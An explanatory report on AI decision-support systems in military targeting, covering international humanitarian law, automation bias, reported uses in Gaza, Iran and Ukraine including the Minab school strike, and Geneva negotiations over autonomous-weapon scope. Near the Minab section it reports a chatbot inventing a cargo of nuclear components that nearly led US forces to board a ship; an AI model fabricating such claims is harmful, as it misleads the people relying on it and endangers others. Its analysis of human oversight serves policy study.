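# Rules for military decision-support systems: from human-machine interaction to international regulation

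## Decision-support systems in targeting and the law that already applies

A military decision-support system is software that gives a person information or advice for a decision, such as which road a convoy should take, where to place an air-defence battery or whether to bomb a building. Armed forces have had such tools for decades. Many newer ones run on artificial intelligence (AI), and some of these help to find, rank and recommend targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, cites reports that Israel has used such systems in Gaza and that Russia and Ukraine have used them in their war.

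Diplomats have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapon systems, which can identify, select and engage targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Decision-support systems have received less attention, as Stewart and Hinds (2023) noted in *Algorithms of war*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes respect for the law of armed conflict. One likely reason is that a person still makes the decision, so the worry about machines that kill on their own does not seem to arise. It may still arise in another form, depending on what the software does and how people work with it.

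### Describing, predicting and recommending

Blanchard and Bruun classify the outputs of these systems by function. A system describes when it filters information or flags something in it, predicts when it forecasts an event such as an enemy troop movement, and recommends when it nominates a target or proposes a course of action. One system may do any or all of these. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* (2024), which combines a report by the researcher Arthur Holland Michel with the ICRC's own observations, illustrates the range. A descriptive tool might classify a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle. A tool that does more might estimate an 85 per cent chance that the vehicle is an enemy tank and a threat, and recommend a strike with long-range artillery.

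What a system does affects how easily a person can catch its mistakes. Anyone with the photograph can check whether it shows a tank, but a prediction often concerns something nobody has observed, such as whether a man is a fighter, which a system might infer partly from whom he knows. The ICRC urges particular caution over systems that predict or recommend.

How a system computes its output also matters. Older tools mostly follow fixed rules. A program that works out an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, for example, gives the same answer to the same input every time, and a user can retrace the calculation. Machine-learning systems derive their rules from examples. After training on many images that people have labelled "missile", such a system classifies a new object by how closely it matches them. This lets it handle problems too complex for anyone to write down as rules. But Holland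 Michel explains that it may give different outputs for similar inputs, and that a user may have no way of telling why it gave a particular output.

### One strike in four phases

Armed forces organise attacks in a targeting cycle, which runs from setting objectives to assessing results. National doctrines differ in the details, but Blanchard and Bruun condense several of them into four phases. An invented example shows how decision-support software fits into the cycle. A brigade is holding a river crossing, and enemy guns are shelling it.

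In the first phase, the commander sets the goal of cutting off the guns' ammunition. Software contributes little here. Wargaming tools may influence such goals indirectly, but Blanchard and Bruun regard meaningful AI support for a commander's overall intent as more aspiration than practice.

The brigade uses its decision-support system most in the second phase, the search for targets. The system combines satellite images, intercepted radio traffic and records of vehicle movements. It describes recent activity at a warehouse on the edge of a town, where eleven lorries have stopped since Monday. It predicts that the warehouse probably holds artillery shells and that another convoy will arrive on Thursday night. It recommends putting the warehouse at the top of a list of six possible targets and striking it with a guided bomb at three in the morning. A separate tool estimates the damage the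 strike would cause to a block of flats across the road. Staff officers and a legal adviser review the file, and the commander approves the target.

In the third phase, execution, an aircraft takes off while software monitors the warehouse and alerts the operations room when a bus pulls up outside. Somebody must then decide whether to continue, wait or call off the attack.

An autonomous weapon would also act in this phase. Instead of sending the aircraft, the brigade could launch an armed drone with instructions to look for lorries of a certain type, inside a square of four kilometres, for two hours. When the drone's sensors match a lorry to that profile, the drone strikes it. People chose the type of target, the area and the time in advance, but nobody chose that particular lorry.

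In the fourth phase the brigade assesses the result. Software compares images from before and after the strike and estimates how much of the stock has burned. It may also recommend a second attack, which sends the staff back to the second phase. In real operations the phases overlap and repeat.

### Carrying out a decision and informing one

The basic contrast follows from the example. An autonomous weapon carries out a targeting decision that people have made in general terms, while a decision-support system informs a decision that a person has yet to make. If the drone mistakes a baker's lorry for an ammunition lorry, it destroys the baker's lorry unless something stops it. If the decision-support system mistakes a flour store for an ammunition depot, nobody comes to harm until a person believes the output and acts on it. Blanchard and Bruun call the risk direct in the case of the autonomous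 weapon and indirect in the case of decision support. (The boundary itself is in dispute, because some equipment can work either way depending on its settings.)

Decision-support systems need different safeguards from autonomous weapons. Precautions for autonomous weapons have centred on limits set in advance, such as the types of target and the length of the mission, and on ways to stop the weapon once the mission is under way. Safeguards for decision-support systems should ensure that users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

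The indirectness of the risk offers less protection than it might seem to, because an officer can reject a bad recommendation but cannot consider information that never reached the screen. Holland Michel describes an intelligence tool that omits a report that later proves important, and a mapping system that misplaces a civilian building and so distorts all the planning that follows. Errors can also pass from system to system. If one program identifies a threat, a second plans the response and a third picks the weapon, a mistake by the first affects every later step, and the person at the end may be unable to evaluate them all.

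### Why armed forces want these systems

The most obvious reason to use decision-support systems in targeting is that sensors and intercepts produce more material than analysts can read. A tool that sorts this material saves them from going through every item by hand. In air defence the need is older and more pressing, because a small crew cannot watch the whole sky.

Speed is the reason that attracts the most attention. Holland Michel cites an experiment, published in 2003, in which a tool for developing courses of action cut a planning process from 16 hours to 20 minutes. The figure is old, and it does not show that the faster plans were better or spared anyone from harm. Armed forces also hope for consistency, since software does not tire or lose concentration, and supporters think it can help correct human bias. The argument about consistency is strongest for rule-based tools and weaker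 for machine learning, where similar inputs may produce different outputs.

There is also a humanitarian case for these systems, which the ICRC's own lawyers take seriously. Commanders have to judge an attack on the information available to them, so a tool that gives them more of it could help them obey the law. In the 2024 post that opened a series on the ICRC's blog, Zhou and Greipl suggest that such systems could gather open-source information about where civilians are and recommend the weapon likely to harm them least. They also want armed forces to invest in systems built specifically to protect civilians, for instance by mapping how power and water networks connect so that planners can foresee a strike's effects beyond the blast. They find hardly any such work under way, and they doubt that armed forces are spending enough on the data these uses need. They also warn that no system can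 repair an unlawful targeting policy, and that it would only apply the policy faster and more widely.

The military and humanitarian arguments conflict over speed. More attacks in a shorter time expose civilians to more danger and leave less chance that someone notices a civilian bus before the bomb falls. The ICRC points out that slowing down, which soldiers call tactical patience, is a recognised way of reducing civilian casualties. The people who organise the work decide whether a system that saves ten hours of reading gives a commander ten more hours to think or allows thirty more strikes.

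### Three rules that bind whatever the tool

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no separate chapter on software. Three of its rules govern most of targeting, and states wrote them into the *Protocol Additional to the Geneva Conventions of 12 August 1949*, usually called Additional Protocol I, in 1977.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell fighters from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. A warehouse full of artillery shells is a military objective, but a decision-support system's probability estimate cannot make a military objective of a warehouse that holds flour for the town.

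Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2012) gives the accepted wording, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Even if the shells are there, the commander must weigh the expected harm to families in the flats across the road against the value of silencing the guns. The test concerns what the attacker could expect beforehand, and the law gives no formula for weighing lives against military advantage. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck conclude that state practice has made this a rule of customary law in every kind of armed conflict. It therefore also binds states that have not joined Additional Protocol I, including the United States and Israel.

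The rule on precautions governs how the attacker plans and carries out an attack. In the next chapter of the same work, *Precautions in Attack (Rules 15–21)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck set out duties to take constant care to spare civilians and to take all feasible precautions to avoid or at least minimise incidental harm to them. For the brigade, this means verifying what is in the warehouse, choosing the weapon and time that endanger the fewest people, and calling off the attack if the bus makes the expected harm excessive.

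The same people hold these duties when software enters the process. States agree, as Blanchard and Bruun record, that the use of both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems must comply with international law, and that people cannot transfer their responsibility to a machine. Commanders may use a computer's analysis, and commonly do. But the ICRC considers that someone who relies solely on one system's output to decide whether an object is a lawful target is unlikely to have met the obligation to assess the available information. Holland Michel considers a series of strikes made on a system's recommendation that harms no civilians. If nobody in the chain of command understood the system and everyone trusted it because of its record, he argues, the good outcome does not prove that they complied with the law. How much reliance the law permits short of that remains unsettled.

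### Human-machine interaction and automation bias

The answer depends partly on human-machine interaction, meaning how people and a system divide tasks, exchange information and influence each other's output, from design to use. Engineers and officers decide what data a system receives and what counts as a match, and the system's ranking then affects which items an analyst looks at first and which the analyst never reaches. Circumstances matter as much as equipment, since an officer who has five hours to examine the warehouse file uses the same software differently from one who has an hour.

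Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In the brigade's case, an analyst might see on a live video feed that people are carrying sacks out of the warehouse, and still leave it on the target list because the system rated it so highly. Zhou and Greipl expect the tendency to be especially strong under pressure, when there is little time to check an output against other information. The ICRC adds that people are more likely to be misled by an output that fits what they already expected. At the extreme, a person still formally makes the decision but approves the system's outputs without scrutiny, which in practice is almost no different from using an autonomous weapon.

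### How the regulatory question arose

The term "human-machine interaction" came into this debate from the talks on autonomous weapons. States hold those talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus. In November 2026 they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The UN General Assembly, in which every member state has a vote, addressed military AI more broadly in resolution 79/239 of December 2024. The summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which began in 2023, bring together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners and lead to voluntary commitments.

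One of the 35 break-out sessions at the first REAIM summit, in The Hague, dealt with decision support. The Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for research in international law, organised the session on 15 February 2023, and Woodcock recorded the discussion in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction*. The organisers asked how to ensure that the "quality and extent of human-machine interaction" was adequate in decision support. They took the phrase from principles that the CCW's expert group had affirmed for autonomous weapons. The last of their eight questions to the panel was what the discussion implied for the international regulation and governance of military AI.

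Klaudia Klonowska, a legal researcher at the institute, argued that the older slogan of "meaningful human control" is inadequate. It presents the human as a separate judge overseeing the machine and treats control as either present or absent, she said, when in practice nobody can cleanly separate the machine's influence on a decision from the person's. Neil Davison of the ICRC was less ready to give the idea up, because a focus on human control or agency ties the debate to people's existing legal duties. He agreed, though, that decision support poses a different problem from autonomous weapons: how to make sure that people keep using their judgement.

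The panel did not agree on regulation. Gregor Pavlin, of the defence company Thales, doubted that any set of regulations could guarantee ethical machines. He expected loopholes and feared that rules would block development. He preferred the approach used in aviation, where manufacturers, authorities and airlines certify systems and discuss problems in a common language, though he accepted that certain technologies might need legal regulation. Jurriaan van Diggelen, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, also liked the comparison, but because flying became safer through continuing work on training, aircraft and infrastructure rather than through any single regulation. Much of the session's practical advice concerned design. Klonowska wanted regulators to study how people and machines produce decisions together, and Davison wanted facts about systems already in use and their effects on civilians.

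These were the views of four specialists, none of them a government delegate, so the session is evidence of how the question came to be asked but not of what states would accept. Davison answered that existing law is the starting point, and that it is an open question whether decision support needs further constraints of its own.

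## What recent wars show about people working with these systems

The facts Davison asked for have come out piecemeal since 2023, mostly from journalists quoting unnamed officers and officials. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, reviewed reported uses by the United States, Ukraine and Israel. They warn that without privileged access it is hard to tell what a system contributed to a particular use of force. Governments also dispute some of the most important reports.

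### Gaza

The Israeli military had AI-based targeting systems before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. In the war that followed, systems such as Gospel and Lavender allowed it to generate targets at unprecedented scale and speed, according to Nadibaidze's *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making*. The most detailed public account of how people worked with these systems is *'Lavender'*, an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

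By their account, Gospel recommended buildings to attack, and Lavender scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad. In the first weeks of the war, Lavender listed as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A third system, Where's Daddy, tracked people on the list and alerted the military when they entered their family homes, so that it could bomb them there. A mistake in the list could therefore kill a man who was not a militant, along with his family.

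Officers checked the names on the list before strikes. One told Abraham of spending about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. At that pace, one person could check all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. The officers also said that the military had approved wide use of the list after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent of them correct. If the same rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people did not belong on it. Confirming a target's sex would catch few of those errors, since most men in Gaza are not fighters. The officers also said that their superiors kept pressing them for more targets, so commanders were partly responsible for the shortage of time.

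In a statement The Guardian published the same month, the Israeli military denied the central claim, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people cleared for attack, and said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Nadibaidze acknowledges that Gospel and Lavender may have been intended as databases, but finds that in practice the military appears to have used them to validate targets.

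These accounts are partly compatible, because directives can require an independent examination that hurried officers do not carry out. Records of what analysts opened, how long they looked and how many names they rejected would help to show whether these examinations took place, but none are public. It is also unknown how many people died because the list was wrong, and how many because the military chose to bomb a correctly identified man at home with his family. On either account a person approved the targets, so a rule that required only human approval would have made no difference.

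### Project Maven before the Iran war

The United States launched Project Maven in 2017 to analyse its drone video with machine-learning software. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reconstructs an early use near the Syrian village of Barisha in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Most of the American surveillance was focused on Baghdadi's compound. Maven detected a nearby vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

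The software had found a vehicle, as it was built to do, but people in the middle of a raid had to decide whether the men inside were fighters. What else the commander knew about the vehicle is not public.

Supporters of Maven have argued that it makes targeting more accurate and spares civilians. Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), a companion analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, looked at early uses in Somalia and found no evidence that the software had reduced harm. Civilian harm rose after Maven was introduced, but the timing alone does not show that Maven caused the increase.

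*Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites Pentagon data, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, in which Maven correctly identified objects roughly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures are old, and the current version may do better. If they were right at the time, an analyst who deferred to the software would often have been accepting a less accurate judgement than their own.

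### Maven in the Iran war

By 2026 the project had grown into the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the American company Palantir, and covered much more of the targeting cycle. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports how Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described its use in Iran at a Palantir conference that March. Stanley said that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and electronic communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified which unit was best placed to strike a target and generated courses of action that specified the munitions. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, adds that Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank them, and that it cuts planning from hours or days to minutes.

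The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and that the total reached 13,000 within a month. The first day's strikes averaged about one target every 86 seconds. That rate does not measure how long anyone spent on each target, because staff can work in parallel and the United States had been compiling target lists for decades. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. This is an outside expert's judgement, and the Pentagon has given no review time that could confirm or refute it.

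Accounts also differ on what large language models did inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti says instead that Claude scanned and summarised documents, and considers such models a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. According to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, a US government legal brief disclosed that the Pentagon also used the Grok model in Maven for operations against Iran. Whether a model summarises documents or suggests targets matters for any rule that sorts systems by function, but outsiders cannot currently tell which Claude did.

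### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. O'Connor reports that 156 civilians died, 120 of them children, while Iranian state media gave a total of 182. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reports that an initial US military inquiry found American forces likely responsible.

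The school building had once belonged to the neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, reports that between 2013 and 2016 a fence went up between the school and the base, the watchtowers came down, three public entrances opened and a sports field appeared on the asphalt. The US Defense Intelligence Agency still coded the building as part of the base. Officers at Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, reportedly drew up the coordinates from that code without checking it against current images.

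Staff had several chances to catch the error. Torpey (2026), in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*, summarises what officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review told Bloomberg about them:

- An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 and logged them, but in a system with no connection to the main database used for targeting.
- Staff fed the site into Maven along with other candidates, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions, though it is unclear why they thought it would.
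- The pace of the opening attack left less time for further confirmation.
- Teams that help commanders to avoid harming civilians had shrunk by roughly 90 per cent across the Defense Department, and Central Command's had gone from ten people to one. No member of these teams reviewed the site before the launch.

Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases contained warnings that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Senior commanders allegedly went ahead anyway, and two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

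The two explanations call for different remedies. Users who wrongly believe that software has checked the age of a record need better training, or software that does check it. Neither remedy would have stopped a commander who had the warning and overrode it. Preventing that would require a rule on who may override such a warning and on what grounds. Both failures may have occurred, among different people at different levels of command.

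Palantir denies that its product was at fault. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that there is no evidence against the software and that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. This shows that an automated check was feasible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask for such features and so do not get them.

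Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2026 that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what role, if any, the company's model Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). If that is true, the maker of a component may be unable to help reconstruct an attack even when it is willing to.

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, reject the emphasis on AI. They say that human analysts built the target list, missed the changes in the satellite images, and either overlooked the school's website and Google Maps listing or failed to record them. Reviewers usually look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before a strike, and if they notice an anomaly, they can ask for software to compare old and new images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established whether anyone asked for that comparison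 at Minab, but the sources' account implies that more automation might have saved the school.

Albergotti wrote in March, six months before officials cited by Bloomberg listed over-reliance on Maven as one of three failures, along with bad intelligence and outdated imagery. Both accounts start from an old record that people had failed to correct. Such records have led to disaster without any AI, and Just Security cites the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which reportedly resulted from an outdated map. The accounts differ on what Maven added. Just Security suggests that if the system used the old code without verifying it, it may have made the error look like the result of sound analysis. This is plausible and fits reports that some users expected Maven to catch contradictions, but it remains a hypothesis until someone publishes what those users saw on their screens.

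The Pentagon's findings might settle this, but it has not released them. According to Cohen, lawmakers say that the investigating officer submitted a report in April and that Central Command has held it since. One US official told Cohen that the report was delayed because failures going back years needed further investigation. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to hold the findings back until after the 3 November midterm elections. More than three weeks after the vote, O'Connor reported that they were still unpublished. The Pentagon has also not publicly answered the more than 120 members of Congress who asked in March what part Maven and other AI tools had played in identifying the site.

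The missing details matter for guilt as well as for design. In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Torpey reports that the mission concluded the United States had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object. Just Security, working from earlier information, thought that a mistake caused by outdated data would probably not be a war crime unless commanders had received specific warnings. Cohen's sources do describe warnings, but these apparently concerned the age of the intelligence on Iranian targets in general, and it is not known whether any mentioned a school.

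Chatbots can also introduce false information by making it up. Torpey mentions an episode, reported in the same week of September, in which a special operations analyst used a chatbot that invented a cargo of nuclear weapon components aboard a Chinese-flagged ship bound for Iran. US forces nearly boarded the ship. Checking the age of records would not have exposed the invention. The analyst would have had to try to trace the claim to a source.

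### Ukraine

In the reports from Gaza and Iran, staffs worked through long lists of proposed targets. Ukrainian forces instead use software, nicknamed "artillery Uber", to connect whoever has spotted the enemy with a gun crew that can fire. Nadibaidze describes two such systems developed in Ukraine, Kropyva and GIS Arta, which combine data from radars, drone footage and other sources, compute where Russian forces are and share the positions with artillery units in real time.

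This changes which errors a person checking a target has to catch. An outdated database entry, like the one that led to the strike on the school in Minab, should matter less when the position comes from a drone currently overhead. The first identification is more likely to be the weak point, because a crew that receives coordinates may be unable to see for itself what is there. These are inferences from how the systems work, since no public figures show how often the systems pass on a wrong position or how often a crew declines to fire.

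Matviyuk, a Ukrainian drone maker, told Livingstone that automatic targeting picks up less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. Pilots therefore have an obvious reason to keep looking at the picture. This is the nearest thing in these wars to a report of human judgement making up for a machine's weakness, but it comes from a developer and concerns targets the software missed. It does not show that pilots would notice if the software wrongly marked a civilian car as military.

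Foreign companies also supply software for Ukrainian targeting. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has said that the company is "responsible for most of the targeting in Ukraine". It is unclear from this supplier's claim what the software does and how people use the results. Even the simpler Ukrainian systems are hard to classify. A position that GIS Arta shares with an artillery unit is formally a description of the battlefield, but the crew may treat it as a target.

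## Deciding which systems a rule should cover

The drafters of an international rule on decision support must decide whether it covers software such as GIS Arta, which formally only describes the battlefield. They need to decide this first because every duty the rule imposes, such as testing a system or recording its use, applies only to the systems it covers.

A rule can cover a system without banning it, as several delegations stressed in the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, which Varella (2025) reported on in *Make It or Break It* for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. France's delegate pointed out on 31 August 2026 that IHL would still govern the use of systems the rule leaves out, according to an automatic transcript of that day's talks (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

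### The characterisation agreed in Geneva

States have not agreed on a scope for decision support, but they have agreed on one for autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026 the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted by consensus a report containing elements of a possible instrument. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, examines its paragraph 25 in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The opening sentence characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system through four elements:

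- It is "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together".
- It is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target".
- It can do this "in a way that results in loss of life".
- It can do this "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

Three sub-paragraphs qualify that sentence. Under (a), a system stays in scope if people have only defined a set of possible targets or their characteristics, but not if they have chosen the specific target or "specific group of targets". Under (b), a system that can kill stays in scope even when someone uses it only to injure people or destroy objects. Sub-paragraph (c) allows states to change the characterisation later.

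An earlier version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) of 18 December, required the combination to be "functionally integrated". Its main sentence did not mention loss of life, and it had no exception for targets that people had already chosen. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states not to weaken the draft's characterisation or reduce its scope. States nevertheless added the words on loss of life the following week. Panama had objected to similar wording because a civilian might lose a limb in an attack but survive. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, replied that sub-paragraph (b) covered such cases.

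Before the report was adopted, In den Bosch recorded how the group understood paragraph 25. According to the United Nations transcript, the words "is capable of" govern everything that follows them. Neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters, and the group had considered but not adopted proposals based on either. Four days earlier, China had proposed limiting the text to systems "designed primarily to cause death to persons". Its delegate worried about covering equipment that marks targets or lights up a battlefield and might kill somebody in extreme circumstances. In den Bosch answered with the example of the 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun, which proved highly effective against tanks. A purpose test would also let manufacturers influence the rule's scope through their product descriptions.

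In den Bosch said that the exception for a "specific group of targets" covers a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. It does not cover a category within which the system picks its own targets. The exception applies if the brigade's commander picks out a column of eleven lorries and sends a missile at it, but not if the commander tells a drone to look for lorries of a certain type inside a square of four kilometres.

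Whether a person or the system selects the individual target matters because the law requires attackers to verify their targets. As the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains, a person who preselects the target can finish verifying it before launch. When the system chooses within a category, it has to determine which individual object to hit.

Several states still saw a loophole. Ireland's delegate argued that an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable as the system operates for longer and over greater distances. In den Bosch tried to address this by adding a reference to "the moment of engagement". Britain's delegate objected that the change would cover weapons already in use, because nobody fixes the precise moment at which a mine, a loitering munition or a precision-guided missile engages its target. Britain preferred "circumstances of engagement". The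 understandings In den Bosch later recorded set no time limit on a human choice, so it is unclear whether a formation someone identified at dawn still counts as a specific group at noon.

Paragraph 25, which In den Bosch called a working characterisation, is not a legal definition. Türkiye stated for the record that the elements as a whole create no new legal obligations. Austria complained to a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had made some fundamental changes at the last minute, according to another transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The wording may change again as the talks continue.

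### What "operating together" might bring in

Australia's delegate told the group on 31 August that Australia understood the text was not meant to cover decision-support systems that provide information to an autonomous weapon. The remark concerned the phrase "functionally integrated". That afternoon, In den Bosch replaced the phrase with "operate together", which he said had the same meaning and left less room for different interpretations. Britain welcomed the change because the older phrase had no agreed definition.

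Sari doubts that the two phrases mean the same thing. Under the older wording, a military weather station that sends data to a missile battery was not part of the weapon, because the battery can function without it. Under the new wording, one could argue that the station and the battery operate together. Military networks make the problem harder. One sensor may spot a possible target, an analysis program may process the data, and a third component may direct the weapon. These roles may change from one attack to the next.

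The emphasis on capability widens the scope further. EJIL: Talk! notes that, on a literal reading, a component might count as part of an autonomous weapon simply because it could contribute to identifying a target. Armed forces might then have to legally review software that nobody regards as a weapon. Sari does not think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but finds it unclear whether states intended it. Australia's statement records one delegation's understanding, and In den Bosch did not mention decision support in the understandings he recorded on 4 September. A negotiator who wants a future rule to include or exclude such software would do better to put that in writing.

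An earlier dispute over the verb "identify" showed how a narrow reading could leave a gap between two sets of rules. Varella reports that in September 2025 some delegations took it to mean recognising an object that matches a target profile, while others took it to mean developing the profile. The ICRC warned that the second reading could limit the text to weapons able to set their own profiles, which many autonomous weapons cannot do. Decision-support software can develop profiles for them, for example by inferring which patterns of behaviour suggest that a man is a fighter. The rule would then cover neither the weapon, because its profile came from elsewhere, nor the software, because it does not fire. Sub-paragraph (a) now prevents this where people define the possible targets in advance.

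### Patriot and the approval button

Some equipment can be a decision-support system in one mode and an autonomous weapon in another. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In manual mode, it detects and selects a target, and a crew member decides whether to fire. With the same radar, missiles and crew, it can also run in "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the selected target by itself.

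Because the test is what a system can do, a Patriot appears to fall within paragraph 25 in either mode. But in manual mode a crew member chooses a specific aircraft or missile, so the exception for specific targets may apply. In den Bosch said that the sentences of sub-paragraph (a) must be read consistently, but he did not explain what this means for a weapon that can switch modes. Czechia's delegate did not want the rule to automatically include air defences and systems that protect vehicles from incoming fire. He argued that how people and machines divide functions in a particular operation should matter as well as the technical architecture.

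Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also wants the definition to depend on how work is divided between operator and system. People choose the category of targets even for an autonomous weapon, so Sari does not regard identification or selection as fully automated. The same paper quotes the US Defense Department's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon, which covers a system "intended to only engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Because this definition depends on intention and paragraph 25 on capability, the same weapon could be classified differently under each.

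A link to fire control, the equipment that aims and fires a weapon, creates the same difficulty for software. Suppose the brigade connects its target-nomination tool to armed drones. In one setting, a drone attacks only after an officer presses a button to approve the target; in another, it attacks after 30 seconds unless the officer objects. If an administrator can switch from the first setting to the second, the combined system can attack without intervention, and paragraph 25 seems to apply even on days when the officer approves every strike. If the manufacturer has made the approval step impossible to bypass, the system seems to fall outside the paragraph, even if the officer approves every target after 20 seconds, about the time one Israeli officer reported spending on each name in Gaza.

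The exception for specific targets could make evasion even easier. The tool could list 50 vehicles, the officer could approve the whole list at once, and the drones could then hunt down those 50. In den Bosch explains that personnel must have "themselves determined" the group. If a hasty approval satisfies this condition, an armed force could use decision support to exempt its drones from the rules on autonomous weapons. If it does not, negotiators will have to specify how much a person must contribute for the choice to count as human.

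These cases support Blanchard and Bruun's argument that configuration, rules of engagement and command can determine what a system does more than its own properties. The two authors recommend examining the conditions under which a system works as a weapon or as an adviser, its technical possibilities, including any connection to a weapon, and its control architecture. The control architecture determines who may authorise what, under which conditions and with how much automation. In the brigade's case, a regulator would need to know who can change the approval setting and what the drone does if nobody answers, which the product's name and accuracy would not show.

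Connections also matter for technical reasons. Conn et al. (2025) describe weapon systems as combining internal components, such as code and sensors, with external ones, such as networks and users' prompts. An error in one component can cause errors in others, and complexity grows with the number of components. An image classifier on an analyst's laptop should therefore be reassessed when someone connects its output to a weapon.

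### Scope by capability or by function

A drafter can adapt the GGE's approach and define scope by what a system can do. Inspectors can examine a capability before anyone uses the system, without relying on the developer's stated intentions. The definition also still applies when the technology changes. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the GGE has mostly not treated AI as an essential feature of autonomous weapons, and some experts classify even landmines as such weapons. The wording would also be more familiar to states that have spent three years negotiating it.

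However, a rule that covers only systems able to attack without human intervention leaves out nearly all decision-support systems of interest. It does not cover a tool that nominates targets if a person has to approve each attack, however little that person does. Removing the requirement that a system be able to engage a target would make the rule too broad, because much ordinary software can help find a target, including a commercial map, a spreadsheet of fuel deliveries and a general-purpose language model.

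Drafters can also narrow a capability test by requiring a system to meet several conditions at once. The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) describes a 2022 Chinese proposal to prohibit only weapons with all five of these characteristics: lethality, full autonomy, impossibility of termination, indiscriminate effects and uncontrolled evolution. A developer could avoid the prohibition by adding a working off switch. The proposal would still have regulated other systems, but a scope clause that required every condition to be met would be just as easy to avoid.

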